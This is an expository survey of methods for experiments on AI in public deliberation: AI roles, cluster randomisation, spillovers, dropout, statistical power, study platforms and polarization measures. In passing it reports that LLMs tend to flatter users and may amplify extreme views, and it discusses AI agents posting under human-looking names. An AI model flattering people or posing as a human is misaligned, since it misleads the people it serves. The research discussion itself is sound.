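# Experiments on how AI in public discussion affects opinions and collective deliberation

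## What human-AI collectives are and what an experiment on them compares

A human-AI collective is a group or network in which people and AI systems exchange messages and affect one another. Examples include a neighbourhood forum with a chatbot among its members and a social media feed where software ranks posts for each reader. Some experiments use simple bots that follow fixed rules, but recent experiments on public discussion more often use a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to interpret and generate language. These experiments test how the AI affects people's opinions, their discussions and the decisions that follow.

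In 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, asked its residents what they wanted from the coming decades. Forecasts had the population of its main city, Bowling Green, doubling in that time. According to Woodruff and Carlson's PBS News Hour report, *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, anyone could add ideas on a website for 33 days and vote other people's ideas up or down. Nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the city, took part and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google, then used an AI tool named Sensemaker to sort and summarise the ideas, which numbered 3,940 according to Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*. Agreement reached 80 percent on over half of the proposals. Doug Gorman, who heads the county government, compared this with an ordinary town hall meeting, where he said 23 people come and 20 of them are unhappy.

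### Five roles for the AI

In Bowling Green the AI came in at the end, as a summariser. It could have entered the same discussion at several other points.

A writing assistant works on a message before anyone else reads it. If a resident types an angry line about traffic, for example, the AI can offer a calmer or clearer version. It can also offer a translation, which matters in a county whose public schools count more than 100 languages. A ranker leaves the wording unchanged but sets the order in which messages appear, or selects which people a reader meets. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a synthesis of network research, pays special attention to rankers. Because a ranker acts on the links between people, it can shift a whole group further than any single member could.

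An AI participant posts messages, either openly as an AI or under a human-looking name, and the others reply to it. A mediator serves the whole group by summarising the discussion, keeping order, or drafting a statement that everyone might accept. Sensemaker was a mediator with a limited role. A private adviser talks with one person outside the group, for instance to explain a zoning proposal the evening before a meeting. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) places this kind of help in a phase of "individual deliberation" before the group meets.

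Other writers divide the field differently. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists moderation, translation, summarization, writing assistance and facilitation, but not ranking or participation. In *Deliberate Lab*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), who built a platform for running group experiments with people and LLMs, use "mediator" for both an agent in a group chat and one in a private exchange. Distinguishing the two is useful because a private adviser reaches the rest of the group only through what its user later says. The broader term "AI-mediated communication" covers every case in which people talk to people while an AI writes, edits, summarizes, explains or selects the messages.

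### Hopes and fears

One reason to hope that AI can help public deliberation is that it could lower the cost. Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons before judging a shared question, and it has mostly happened in small, expensive settings. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, and even well-funded deliberative events include no more than a few hundred. An LLM can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate a discussion, and each extra person adds little to the cost. AI could also answer factual questions on the spot from vetted sources and catch insults before they start a quarrel. Ranking systems could steer attention towards posts likely to increase mutual understanding, as Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues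 (2023) describe in *Machine culture*. People who cannot attend an evening meeting could still take part. One Bowling Green resident told PBS that the survey worked because people could fill it in before work or during a lunch break.

The worry is that AI could steer public discussion and make it more uniform. Enríquez and colleagues, who favour the technology, concede that LLMs lean towards Western cultural values and tend to flatter their users, which can amplify extreme views. A ranker built to maximise engagement promotes moral outrage because people pay attention to it. Summaries also steer discussion. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every act of compression determines what stays visible and what disappears, and minority views are the most likely to disappear. Discussion can become more uniform without bad intent from anyone. If one model edits thousands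 of posts, its habits of phrasing and emphasis appear in all of them, and Brinkmann and colleagues note that biases tend to strengthen as people pass material on. Officials may also find it harder to tell who is speaking. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, writes that AI has made public comment easier to produce and much harder to trust.

### Why watching users is not enough

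In the Bowling Green project, the county offered the same website to everybody, so the project was not an experiment in the sense that matters here, although PBS called it one. Residents voted before the summary went out, so the summary cannot have caused their agreement. To learn how the summary affected opinions, the county would have had to withhold it from some residents and compare the two groups.

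Comparing people who choose to use an AI with people who don't cannot replace an experiment, because the two groups may already differ. Suppose a town offers a writing assistant on its forum, and a month later the residents who used it rate a new bus line at 60 out of 100 on average, while the others rate it at 50. The users may have been younger or keener on buses from the start. If they would have given the line 57 without the AI, it raised their average by three points, and the other seven came from self-selection. Researchers cannot observe the 57, because these residents did use the AI. Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded traits, such as age or income.

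People who take part in public discussion are heavily self-selected. Sanchez cites research on 115 Californian cities, which found that speakers at public hearings were older and more likely to be white, male and homeowners than their neighbours.

Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the AI. The two groups are then alike on average before the discussion starts, even in traits that no one measured. The group without the AI shows roughly how the other group would have turned out without it, with an error that shrinks as the groups grow. Random assignment doesn't make volunteers resemble the public, so an experiment on 8,000 volunteers can measure the AI's effect on them very well and still give a wrong estimate of its effect on people who didn't volunteer.

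The treatment is the condition that includes the AI feature under study, and the control is the condition it is compared with. The outcome is what the researchers measure afterwards, here the rating of the bus line. The effect size is how much the outcome differs between the two conditions. Researchers can state it in the original units, here three points out of 100, or divide it by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread, to get Cohen's d. With averages of 60 and 57 and a standard deviation of 20, d is 3/20, or 0.15. Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone would easily produce such a difference. In a very large experiment, an effect can be statistically significant even if it is too small to matter.

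Preregistration means that researchers publicly file their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they see the data. It matters more than usual in this field because one group chat yields dozens of possible measures, from the tone of the messages to the distance between final opinions. A researcher who chooses among them afterwards will nearly always find one that appears to show an effect.

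Much also hangs on the choice of control. Someone who uses a writing assistant spends extra time looking at their own words, and that pause might cool a quarrel without any AI. An active control gives the comparison group a similar task with the AI feature taken out. Reasonable choices for the five roles would be these:

| Role of the AI | Treatment | A possible active control |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | The AI suggests a new wording before a person posts | People reread and revise their own post |
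| Ranker | The AI orders the posts | The newest posts come first |
| Participant | An AI agent holds a seat in the group | Another person holds that seat |
| Mediator | The AI drafts the group's summary | A human mediator drafts it |
| Private adviser | The AI answers questions before the meeting | People read a briefing on the same facts |

Comparing an AI mediator with no mediator shows whether that kind of mediation helps. Testing whether the AI does better or worse than a human mediator requires comparing the two directly.

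### Three levels of outcome

Enríquez and colleagues sort the benefits of deliberation into individual, community and systemic ones, and the outcomes of experiments need to be divided in much the same way. Individual outcomes include what a person thinks about the bus line, how sure they are, and what they know. Group outcomes include how closely members agree, whether like-minded people cluster together, and the quality of the reasons they give each other. Democratic outcomes include votes, trust in institutions, and the losing side's willingness to accept a decision.

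A result at one level does not determine the result at the next. Suppose ten residents all rate the bus line at 50, and after a discussion five rate it at 40 and five at 60. The average is still 50, but the group is now divided. If the two halves then swapped ratings, every resident would have changed their mind, but the group would be as divided as before. Even in a group that reaches agreement, trust could fall once members learn that a machine drafted the statement they signed.

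### Why collectives need experiments of their own

Each person's message becomes someone else's input, so even a careful measurement of the AI's effect on one person can't be multiplied by the population to get its effect on the group.

Multiplying an AI's effect on one isolated user by the number of users can give the wrong total for a group. Suppose an AI moves each user's opinion by 1 point when the user works alone, and that in a group everyone also moves by half of the average shift among the others. If all members use the AI, the average shift *m* satisfies *m* = 1 + 0.5*m*, so *m* = 2, twice what an experiment on isolated users would find. If members instead move in the opposite direction by half of the others' average shift, then *m* = 1 − 0.5*m*, so *m* is about 0.67. Members who don't use the AI also shift when others in their group use it, so experimenters often have to assign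 whole groups to a condition.

In that toy group, doubling the share of AI users doubles the effect. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a less regular pattern. Participants met in random pairs over 40 rounds and gradually settled on a common description of an abstract shape. When LLM agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions resembled each other 8 percent more than in the all-human group. At a third, the resemblance fell 23 percent below the human level. At a half it was still 14.5 percent below, and at three quarters it recovered. Agreement was strong with both few and many agents, but people with few agents settled on descriptions like a sitting rabbit, while the group with many listed triangles and squares. A measure of agreement alone would have missed this change in content, which is the change that critics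 of AI in public discussion fear most. However, the task was a non-political game, and the condition with the smallest share of AI contained only three agents, which implies a single group of 24. Other teams need to replicate the pattern before anyone relies on it.

Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*, call for a "new sociology of humans and machines" and give three reasons why mixed groups differ from human ones. First, machines behave differently from people, so an undetected agent that never tires will change a discussion even if everyone treats it as a person. Second, people behave differently towards machines, for example by cooperating less with a partner they know to be a bot, and machines also respond to one another. Third, suspecting that bots are present can change how people treat each other. Stronger influence on individuals can even mean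 weaker influence on the group. In some simulations, mildly persuasive bots spread their message further than pushy ones because they do not drive their followers away.

Their account covers autonomous agents but leaves out recommender systems and people who write with a machine's help. Brinkmann and colleagues address much of what is missing with the idea of machine culture, which is culture that machines mediate or generate. Culture changes as new variants appear, people pass them on, and some catch on while others fade. AI can now act at each step. An AI participant supplies new arguments, an AI adviser passes on old ones, and an AI ranker helps determine which survive. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of likely consequences tentative conjectures.

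The same caution applies to the synthesis by Hemmatian and colleagues. The results from the description game fit its central claim, that a hybrid group is not a weighted average of its humans and machines. But Hemmatian and colleagues describe many of their more specific predictions as conjectures for others to test, and the existing evidence comes largely from small, short studies. One prediction is that a few well-placed AI agents help a group while a large share of them harms it. The recovery in agreement that Chen and colleagues saw when AI agents made up three quarters of the group does not necessarily contradict this, because the prediction concerns performance, trust and shared understanding, and a group could agree strongly and still do badly on all three.

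To test such predictions, Hemmatian and colleagues propose comparing human-only, AI-only and hybrid groups while holding the task and the network fixed. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, adopted this three-way comparison, though they ran the human-only and hybrid networks only once each. The human-only group shows what happens without AI, and the AI-only group helps show whether the hybrid group's results simply fall between those of the other two. Tsvetkova and colleagues would also compare AI agents that people know about with agents that they don't, since knowing that an agent is an AI can change how people behave. Experimenters also need to specify whether AI agents replace people or join them. Replacing half the members of a group with AI also halves the number of people in it, whereas adding AI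 to a full group makes the group larger, so the two designs measure different effects.

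## Assigning people and AI to groups: randomisation, spillovers, dropout and sample size

Once researchers have chosen the AI's role and a control, they have to decide whether to randomise individuals, discussion groups, sessions made up of several groups, or whole networks. If an AI privately advises people who never meet, researchers can randomise each person separately. A bot that posts in a group chat reaches everyone there, so researchers have to assign the whole chat to the same condition. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two experiments of this kind, with 1,786 and 2,611 people. Small groups discussed AI in healthcare either with a bot that brought up missing arguments or without it.

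In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) had to randomise whole sessions of 6 to 15 people rather than chat groups, because participants could switch groups between rounds and carry what they had read into the next group.

The unit of randomisation also depends on what the researchers want to know. If a town plans to give every forum member a writing assistant, researchers need to compare forums where everyone has it with forums where nobody does. If a resident is deciding whether to switch the assistant on, given what the neighbours are doing, researchers need to compare people with and without it in the same forum. The two experiments can give different answers even if both are flawless.

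### When 557 people count as 210

Suppose three people discuss a new bus line, one of them mentions that the old line was always late, and all three then rate the new line lower. A researcher who treats the three drops as independent counts the effect of one remark three times, so the result looks more precise than it is.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how serious the problem is. It is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between groups and not between people within a group. At ρ = 0, members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and at ρ = 1 they all give the same answer. For groups of *m* people, the design effect is

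1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of participants by the design effect gives the number of unconnected people who would yield the same precision. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 people deliberate in groups of three. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, and the 1,173 people count as about 838. The experiment by Huq and colleagues had 557 people in 60 sessions, an average of 9.3 per session. With the same ρ, the design effect is about 2.66, and the 557 people count as about 210.

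| Assumed ρ | 1,173 people in groups of three count as | 557 people in 60 sessions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,066 | 394 |
| 0.2 | 838 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 587 | 108 |
| 1 | 391 | 60 |

In the last row, only the number of groups is left. The intraclass correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and fairly cautious by the standards of education research. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.20, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.01 to 0.10 as typical for clinical sites and teaching programmes. However, the correlation may well be higher among people who have just tried to agree on a policy, at least for their opinions of that policy, because students in a seminar group don't spend the whole course settling one question together.

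Unequal group sizes reduce precision slightly further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, written for a stroke study, uses a correction by Kerry and Bland that replaces *m* with *m*(1 + *cv*²), where *cv* is the standard deviation of group size divided by its mean. For the 60 sessions, *cv* is about 0.27, which reduces the 210 to about 199.

Adding people to each group increases the effective sample size by less and less, while adding groups can increase it without limit. With *k* groups, the effective sample size can never exceed *k*/ρ, so 60 groups at ρ = 0.2 give an effective sample size of at most 300, even if each group has a thousand people.

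### How many groups an experiment needs

Some outcomes exist only for the group, such as the quality of its discussion or how strongly like-minded members cluster together. Each group then supplies one number. With *k* groups in each of two conditions, the smallest difference that an experiment can reliably detect is about

2.8 × √(2/*k*)

standard deviations. The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two averages. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of passing that threshold if the true difference is as large as stated. That chance is the experiment's statistical power.

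The formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.89 for 20 groups per condition, the number of sessions Huq and colleagues had, and 0.35 for 130 groups, close to what Li and colleagues had. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) divided 680 people into groups of five and the groups into five conditions. This left about 27 groups per condition, for which the smallest detectable difference is about 0.76. Effects in this field are often closer to 0.3, so a sample that is large for a survey can be too small for a question about groups.

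Li and colleagues state that their sample had over 80 percent power to detect an effect of about 0.30. The simple formula would require 174 groups per condition for that, but they had between 128 and 132. Their analysis adjusts for members' starting opinions and demographics, which removes some of the variation between groups. The claim would hold if these factors explained about a quarter of that variation. Subtracting a pre-treatment measure of the outcome can also reduce the variation, if groups' scores before and after treatment are correlated strongly enough.

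The formula uses standard deviations between groups, which are smaller than those between people because averaging evens out individual differences. At ρ = 0.2, the standard deviation of the averages of groups of three is about 0.68 times that of individual answers. A difference of 0.35 standard deviations between such group averages is therefore about 0.24 standard deviations in a survey of individuals, so readers can't compare Cohen's *d* for groups directly with Cohen's *d* for people.

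Low power also exaggerates the effects that reach significance. With 20 groups per condition and no adjustment, an estimated difference must exceed about 0.62 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.3, the experiment will detect it only about 15 percent of the time, and when it does, the estimate will be at least twice the true difference.

An experiment with only one run per condition can't separate the effect of AI from chance differences between runs. In a network where people revise each other's statements, a well-phrased sentence in the first round can spread to everyone by the last, but in a second run nobody might write it. Researchers need at least two runs of the same condition to estimate how much runs vary by chance, because the formula for variance divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero for a single run. Recruiting more people for the same run doesn't change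 this.

Gaubert and colleagues could therefore run statistical tests only on their AI-only networks, which they ran 21 times. Judging by the published confidence interval, the final polarization of those runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is larger than the difference between the one human network and the one hybrid network. The error bars in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), a storytelling experiment on similar networks, show the standard deviation across participants, which doesn't indicate how much the results of another run might have differed.

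### Separating direct effects from spillovers

Interference, or spillover, occurs when one participant's treatment affects another participant's outcome. In the earlier toy group, the AI moves each user by 1 point, and everyone also moves by half of the others' average shift. If a share *p* of a large group uses the AI, the average shift is 2*p*, so users move by 1 + *p* and non-users by *p*.

| Share of members with AI | Shift of members with AI | Shift of members without AI |
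|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2 | – |

Randomising individuals within mixed groups gives a difference of 1 at every share of users, because the spillover raises the results of users and non-users equally. Comparing groups made up entirely of users with groups that have none gives a difference of 2, but this design can't show how much of the difference came from the AI and how much from the other members.

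A two-stage design recovers both parts. Researchers first draw a share for each group by lot, for example none or half, and then draw the individuals within each group who get the AI. Basse and Feller (2016), in *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, write *Y*(1,1) for the average outcome of treated people in treated groups, *Y*(1,0) for untreated people in treated groups, and *Y*(0,0) for people in groups with no treatment. Three comparisons follow:

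- Primary effect: *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(0,0)
- Spillover effect: *Y*(1,0) − *Y*(0,0)
- Direct effect: *Y*(1,1) − *Y*(1,0), which is the primary effect minus the spillover

In the toy group with half the members using AI, these are 1.5, 0.5 and 1. Their names vary by field. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* calls the primary effect the total effect. This trial randomised Honduran villages to a dosage and then randomised households within them.

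Basse and Feller apply the method to letters that told parents in Philadelphia how many school days their child had missed. The experiment covered 3,876 households with at least two eligible students. Researchers randomly selected about two-thirds of the households, then one student in each to be the subject of the letters. The siblings' attendance also improved, by roughly 60 to 80 percent as much as that of the students named. Counting the siblings lowered the cost of an extra day at school from around $5 to around $3. Basse and Feller also cite voter mobilisation studies in which the spillover within a household was between one-third and two-thirds of the primary effect. Whether a tool for public discussion looks useful could easily depend on spillovers of this size.

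*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used the same logic to test an AI adviser. It first randomly assigned two-thirds of the participating physicians to an exposed group. Half of the patients who booked with these physicians then got access to a chatbot before their appointment. Comparing the two halves gives the chatbot's direct effect. Comparing the exposed physicians' patients who had no chatbot with the patients of unexposed physicians shows whether seeing chatbot-prepared patients changed how physicians treat everyone. The same design could be used in discussion groups, with some members consulting an AI beforehand and the rest hearing what they learned.

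Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure this, because everyone in a group had prepared in the same way. Møller and colleagues came closer by giving whole groups an AI tool that members were free to ignore. They report that later conversation got worse even among people who didn't use it, but those people chose not to use it, which brings back self-selection. In the groups with a chat assistant, 94 percent of members used it at least once, so only about seven people never did. If the researchers had randomly chosen which members of each group were offered the tool, they could have compared those not offered it with members of control groups.

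Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, analyse the statistical power of such designs. They distinguish pure controls, who are in groups where nobody is treated, from within-group controls, who are untreated but have treated neighbours. To measure spillovers on untreated people, an experiment needs groups with at least two different shares of treated people, one of them strictly between zero and one. Using more shares lets researchers measure how the effect changes as AI users become more common, which matters if the pattern is as irregular as the one Chen and colleagues saw in their description game. However, it reduces the power of the simple comparison between treated people and pure controls. A team with only 60 groups probably has to choose between measuring that pattern and making the simple comparison.

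Researchers don't strictly need to draw the shares in a separate stage. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) proves that they can identify spillovers as long as every possible assignment has some chance of occurring. If a coin flip assigns each person in groups of three, one group in eight will have no AI users and one in eight will have only AI users. In groups of ten, only one in 1,024 would have no AI users, so a separate stage is more practical for larger groups.

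All of this assumes partial interference, meaning that influence stays within the group. Basse and Feller note that friends from different households who skip school together would violate this assumption. Participants who switch chat groups also violate it, unless the whole session counts as the group, and an open social media platform may have no closed groups. The analysis also usually assumes that only the number of treated members matters, not who they are, which is doubtful in a discussion where one person writes half the messages.

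Some researchers first test for spillovers and, if they find none, test for a treatment effect as if participants had not influenced each other. Because both tests use the same data, the second needs a correction, and *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) shows how to make it valid given that the first found nothing. Even with this correction, a small experiment can easily miss a spillover that exists.

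### Dropout and groups that form after treatment

Li and colleagues recruited 1,465 people. Of these, 1,253 reached the stage where the software formed groups, and 1,173 were in the 391 groups where all three members finished. A fifth of the recruits were therefore not in a discussion that could be analysed. The researchers had randomly assigned people to conditions before a seven-minute task, and a waiting room then matched people who had done the same task. If the task affected who dropped out, it also affected the make-up of the groups.

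The share of people who left did not differ significantly between the conditions (*p* = 0.574), which is reassuring, but similar shares can leave for different reasons. An irrelevant video may drive away impatient people, while a writing exercise may drive away those who dislike writing. Li and colleagues matched people on opinions they had stated before the task. If they had used opinions stated afterwards, the task itself could have changed which groups contained a disagreement.

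Discarding incomplete groups multiplies the losses from dropout. If 5 percent of people drop out independently, researchers lose 14 percent of groups of three, 23 percent of groups of five and 40 percent of groups of ten. Huq and colleagues excluded only sessions with fewer than six people or more than 25 percent dropout. They preregistered this rule, but such a rule can still bias the comparison if the AI affects who leaves.

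Uneven dropout can make a helpful AI mediator look harmful, as an invented example shows. Each condition has 100 groups, of which 80 are calm and 20 quarrelsome. Calm groups score 60 out of 100 for the quality of their discussion with or without the mediator. Quarrelsome groups score 30 without it and 40 with it, so the mediator raises the average from 54 to 56. But if the quarrelsome groups disband without the mediator and stay together with it, the researchers compare 80 calm control groups, which average 60, with 100 mediated groups, which average 56. They conclude that the mediator lowers the quality of discussion by 4 points, when it raises it by 2.

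Intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the condition they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. It works well when some people ignore a tool. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues, between 64 and 94 percent of members, depending on the tool, used the one they were offered at least once. Comparing everyone offered a tool with the control group gives the effect of offering it. Baird and colleagues point out that in two-stage designs, people may be more willing to use a tool when more of their neighbours have it, so part of a spillover may come from increased uptake.

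Keeping people who drop out in the analysis doesn't fill in their missing answers. To measure individual opinions, researchers can send the final survey to everyone they assigned, including those who left early. Missing data on discussion quality is harder to handle, because researchers can't measure a discussion that never took place.

When outcomes are missing, the honest approach is to report bounds, which researchers calculate by filling the gaps first with the worst possible values and then with the best. If the 20 missing control groups in the example had all scored 0, the control average would be 48, and if they had all scored 100, it would be 68. The mediator's effect therefore lies between −12 and +8. This range includes the true value of +2 but is too wide to show whether the mediator raises or lowers scores.

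Researchers can narrow the bounds if they assume that the mediator never makes a group fall apart. They first drop the lowest-scoring fifth of the mediated groups and compare the remaining 80 with the control groups. They then repeat the comparison, dropping the highest-scoring fifth instead. The range shrinks to between −5 and 0, but it now describes only groups that would have stayed together with or without the mediator, which leaves out the quarrelsome groups that the mediator kept together.

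Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it afterwards. A team testing an AI mediator or writing assistant can wait until a group is complete before randomly assigning it to a condition, so that nobody can leave because of the AI before the discussion begins. This order is harder to keep when the AI prepares people before they meet, because if the team forms the groups first, one person who quits during the preparation breaks up a group.

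### Software for live groups and for chains

Much of this work depends on software that gets strangers into the same discussion at the right moment. Deliberate Lab does this for live groups. Qian and colleagues opened it to outside researchers in October 2024, and over 12 months 88 experimenters and 9,195 participants used it. The experimenters set up 597 experiments, but of the 222 for which Qian and colleagues still had detailed records, 74 percent had no participants and were mostly trials of the set-up.

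Participants typically enter a lobby, read the instructions and answer a survey. The software then groups them by arrival time or by their answers, for instance to put people with opposing views together, and releases anyone it can't match within a time limit. During the session, experimenters can see who has gone quiet, send an attention check, and remove or replace someone. In one year they removed 393 people, and participants passed 75 percent of the 527 attention checks. Replacing someone lets the group continue, but the newcomer has missed part of the discussion, so the analysis should record who arrived late.

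LLM agents can join as participants, mediate the group chat or advise one person privately. Early versions answered almost every message, and faster models later took over the conversation, so the developers added a simulated typing speed. Researchers need to report settings like this, because an agent that posts three times as often as the people around it is a different treatment from one that posts as often as they do. The agents only react to messages and never start a conversation. The platform handles text but not speech or video.

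PsyNet suits experiments in which people never meet. *Active Inference with People* (Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison, 2026) describes it as a Python framework that recruits and pays participants automatically and lets one person's task depend on what earlier people did. It stores each stage of the material in a node and links the nodes into chains or networks. In Gaubert and colleagues' networks, a participant read the neighbouring statements, revised one and left. PsyNet recruited someone for a position only after the neighbouring positions from the previous round were full. AI agents can fill positions too. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), a story passed through planning, writing, review and revision, and the researchers varied which stages a human handled.

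The same people can also contribute to many networks. In *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025), a study of singing and rating with 2,404 participants, each person took part in every type of network but contributed only a small part of any single network. This prevents differences between people from being mistaken for differences between network types, but networks that share contributors are not fully independent.

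| | Deliberate Lab | PsyNet |
|---|---|---|
| How participants interact | Live, in a shared chat | In turn, by building on earlier responses |
| What one dropout costs | Possibly the whole group | Usually one response, which the next recruit can supply |
| Materials | Text | Text, images, audio, video, drawings and games |
| Skills needed | No programming for standard designs | Python |
| Testing before launch | AI participants in trial groups | Simulated runs of the whole experiment |

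Deliberate Lab is better suited to studying how people answer each other, since nobody in a PsyNet chain can ask an earlier participant what they meant. PsyNet makes it easier to follow a statement as it passes from person to person, but repeating a large network requires many participants. One human-only run by Gaubert and colleagues needed 200 people because the network had 25 positions and eight rounds. Twenty such runs would need 4,000 people, while 130 live groups of three need 390.

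## Measuring opinion change, polarization and the quality of discussion

In most experiments in this field, people rate a policy, talk or use an AI, and then rate the policy again. Li and colleagues collected ratings on a seven-point scale before the preparation task, after it, and after the group discussion. The signed change is the later rating minus the earlier one, and its average shows whether people moved towards the policy or away from it overall. The absolute change ignores direction. If one resident's rating of a proposed bus line goes from 3 to 5 and another's goes from 5 to 3, the average signed change is 0 and the average absolute change is 2.

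If an AI adviser pushes everyone the same way, the effect appears in the average signed change in opinion, but if it makes people reconsider in different directions, the effect may appear only in the absolute change. Absolute change is harder to interpret because it can't be negative, so random error raises its average instead of canceling out. Even if nobody changes their mind, random error with a standard deviation of half a point in each answer produces an average absolute change of about 0.56 points. The averages of 0.73 to 0.79 in Li and colleagues' three conditions probably include some of this error.

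People can also become more or less certain while their rating stays the same. Li and colleagues asked about certainty only after the preparation task, because asking earlier might have set people thinking. They can therefore compare certainty between conditions, but they can't measure how much it changed during the task.

People may report one opinion in a private survey and express another in front of a group. *Measuring and moderating opinion polarization in social networks* (Matakos, Terzi and Tsaparas, 2017) uses a standard model that separates the two. In the model, each person has a fixed internal opinion between −1 (against) and 1 (in favour). Their expressed opinion is a weighted average of this opinion and the opinions their neighbours express. Suppose a resident fully supports the bus line, three neighbours express full opposition, and all four opinions have equal weight. The resident's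 expressed opinion is then (1 − 3)/4 = −0.5, and a researcher who had only the transcript would count this supporter as an opponent.

Gaubert and colleagues asked participants for the answer their group would most likely agree with, so their results describe what people thought others would accept. When the researchers asked AI agents for their own opinion instead, the final spread of opinions was 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the original wording.

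### Change that the study itself produces

Asking people the same question twice can change their answers even if nothing happens in between, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured it using two large deliberative polls, which survey a representative sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated small-group discussion. Both polls had control groups that only filled in the survey twice. In these groups, opinions moved closer together on 69 of 71 questions in one poll and on 43 of 44 in the other, with a median fall in variance of about 6 to 7 percent. Without a control group, a team testing an AI mediator could easily have credited the mediator with that convergence.

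Extreme answers also tend to become milder by chance. Someone who rates a policy 10 out of 10 can only stay there or move down, and the first 10 may have been partly random error. Goyal and colleagues measure this "stance softening" as the correlation between people's first rating and their later change, with the sign reversed. If both answers were random, this measure would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. Median softening was 0.58 and 0.53 in the control groups, and 0.59 and 0.56 among people who deliberated. Nearly all of the softening therefore occurred without deliberation.

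A control group that only answers surveys does not control for demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asks how opponents might reason can probably tell which answer would please the researchers when asked to rate their own empathy with opponents. People who watched an unrelated video get no such hint. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the people who reflected in writing without AI answered the same questions as those who used the chatbot, so they are the safer comparison group for self-reported empathy.

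Researchers can also reduce the problem by measuring what people do, such as which group they join, or by asking about opinions days later in a survey that looks unrelated. They can also tell a random subset of participants which result the study is expected to find. If telling them moves ratings by only 0.1 points, participants' own guesses about the expected result are unlikely to explain an effect of 0.5 points.

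### Spread and clustering

Opinion polarization describes how far apart a group's opinions are, and the usual measure is their variance:

*P* = (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)²

Here *z*ᵢ is person *i*'s opinion, *z̄* is the average opinion and *N* is the number of people. Goyal and colleagues divide by *N* − 1 instead, which makes little difference in a large sample but raises a variance from 2 to 2.5 in a group of five.

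Groups with very different spreads of opinion can have the same variance. If 50 people rate a bus line 3 out of 10 and 50 rate it 7, the group is split into two camps and the variance is 4. The variance is also 4 if 84 people rate it 5, eight rate it 0 and eight rate it 10, even though most of the group is in the centre. Variance also doesn't measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the opposing one, which needs separate questions.

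Gaubert and colleagues attribute their variance formula to Matakos and colleagues, whose index is actually the average of *z*ᵢ², the squared distance from neutral. This equals the variance plus the square of the average opinion. If everyone is fully in favour, the variance is 0 but the original index is 1, its maximum. The original also uses expressed opinions from the model, so it depends on who is connected to whom. In an example from Matakos and colleagues with ten people at −1 and ten at 1, the index is 0.03 when they mix at random and 0.30 when people mostly talk to their own side.

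To measure clustering separately from spread, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, introduced the neighbour correlation index:

NCI = correlation between *z*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ

where *n*ᵢ is the average opinion of person *i*'s neighbours. Stance assortativity is closely related but counts ties instead of people. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, gives the formula for numerical traits, which for ties without a direction is

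*r* = Σ *xy* [*e*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*)*a*(*y*)] / σ²

The sum runs over all pairs of opinions *x* and *y*. The term *e*(*x*, *y*) is the share of ties that link opinion *x* to opinion *y*, *a*(*x*) is the share of tie ends at opinion *x*, and σ² is the variance of opinions across tie ends. If people mix at random in a large network, *e*(*x*, *y*) equals *a*(*x*)*a*(*y*) and *r* is 0.

A hypothetical example shows how the measures differ. Eight people each support (1) or oppose (−1) a proposal, and each talks to two neighbours.

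| Arrangement | Variance | Neighbour correlation index | Assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate circles of four, one for and one against | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One circle, with the four supporters side by side | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| One circle, with supporters and opponents alternating | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One circle, with seven supporters and one opponent | 0.44 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| One circle, with eight supporters | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

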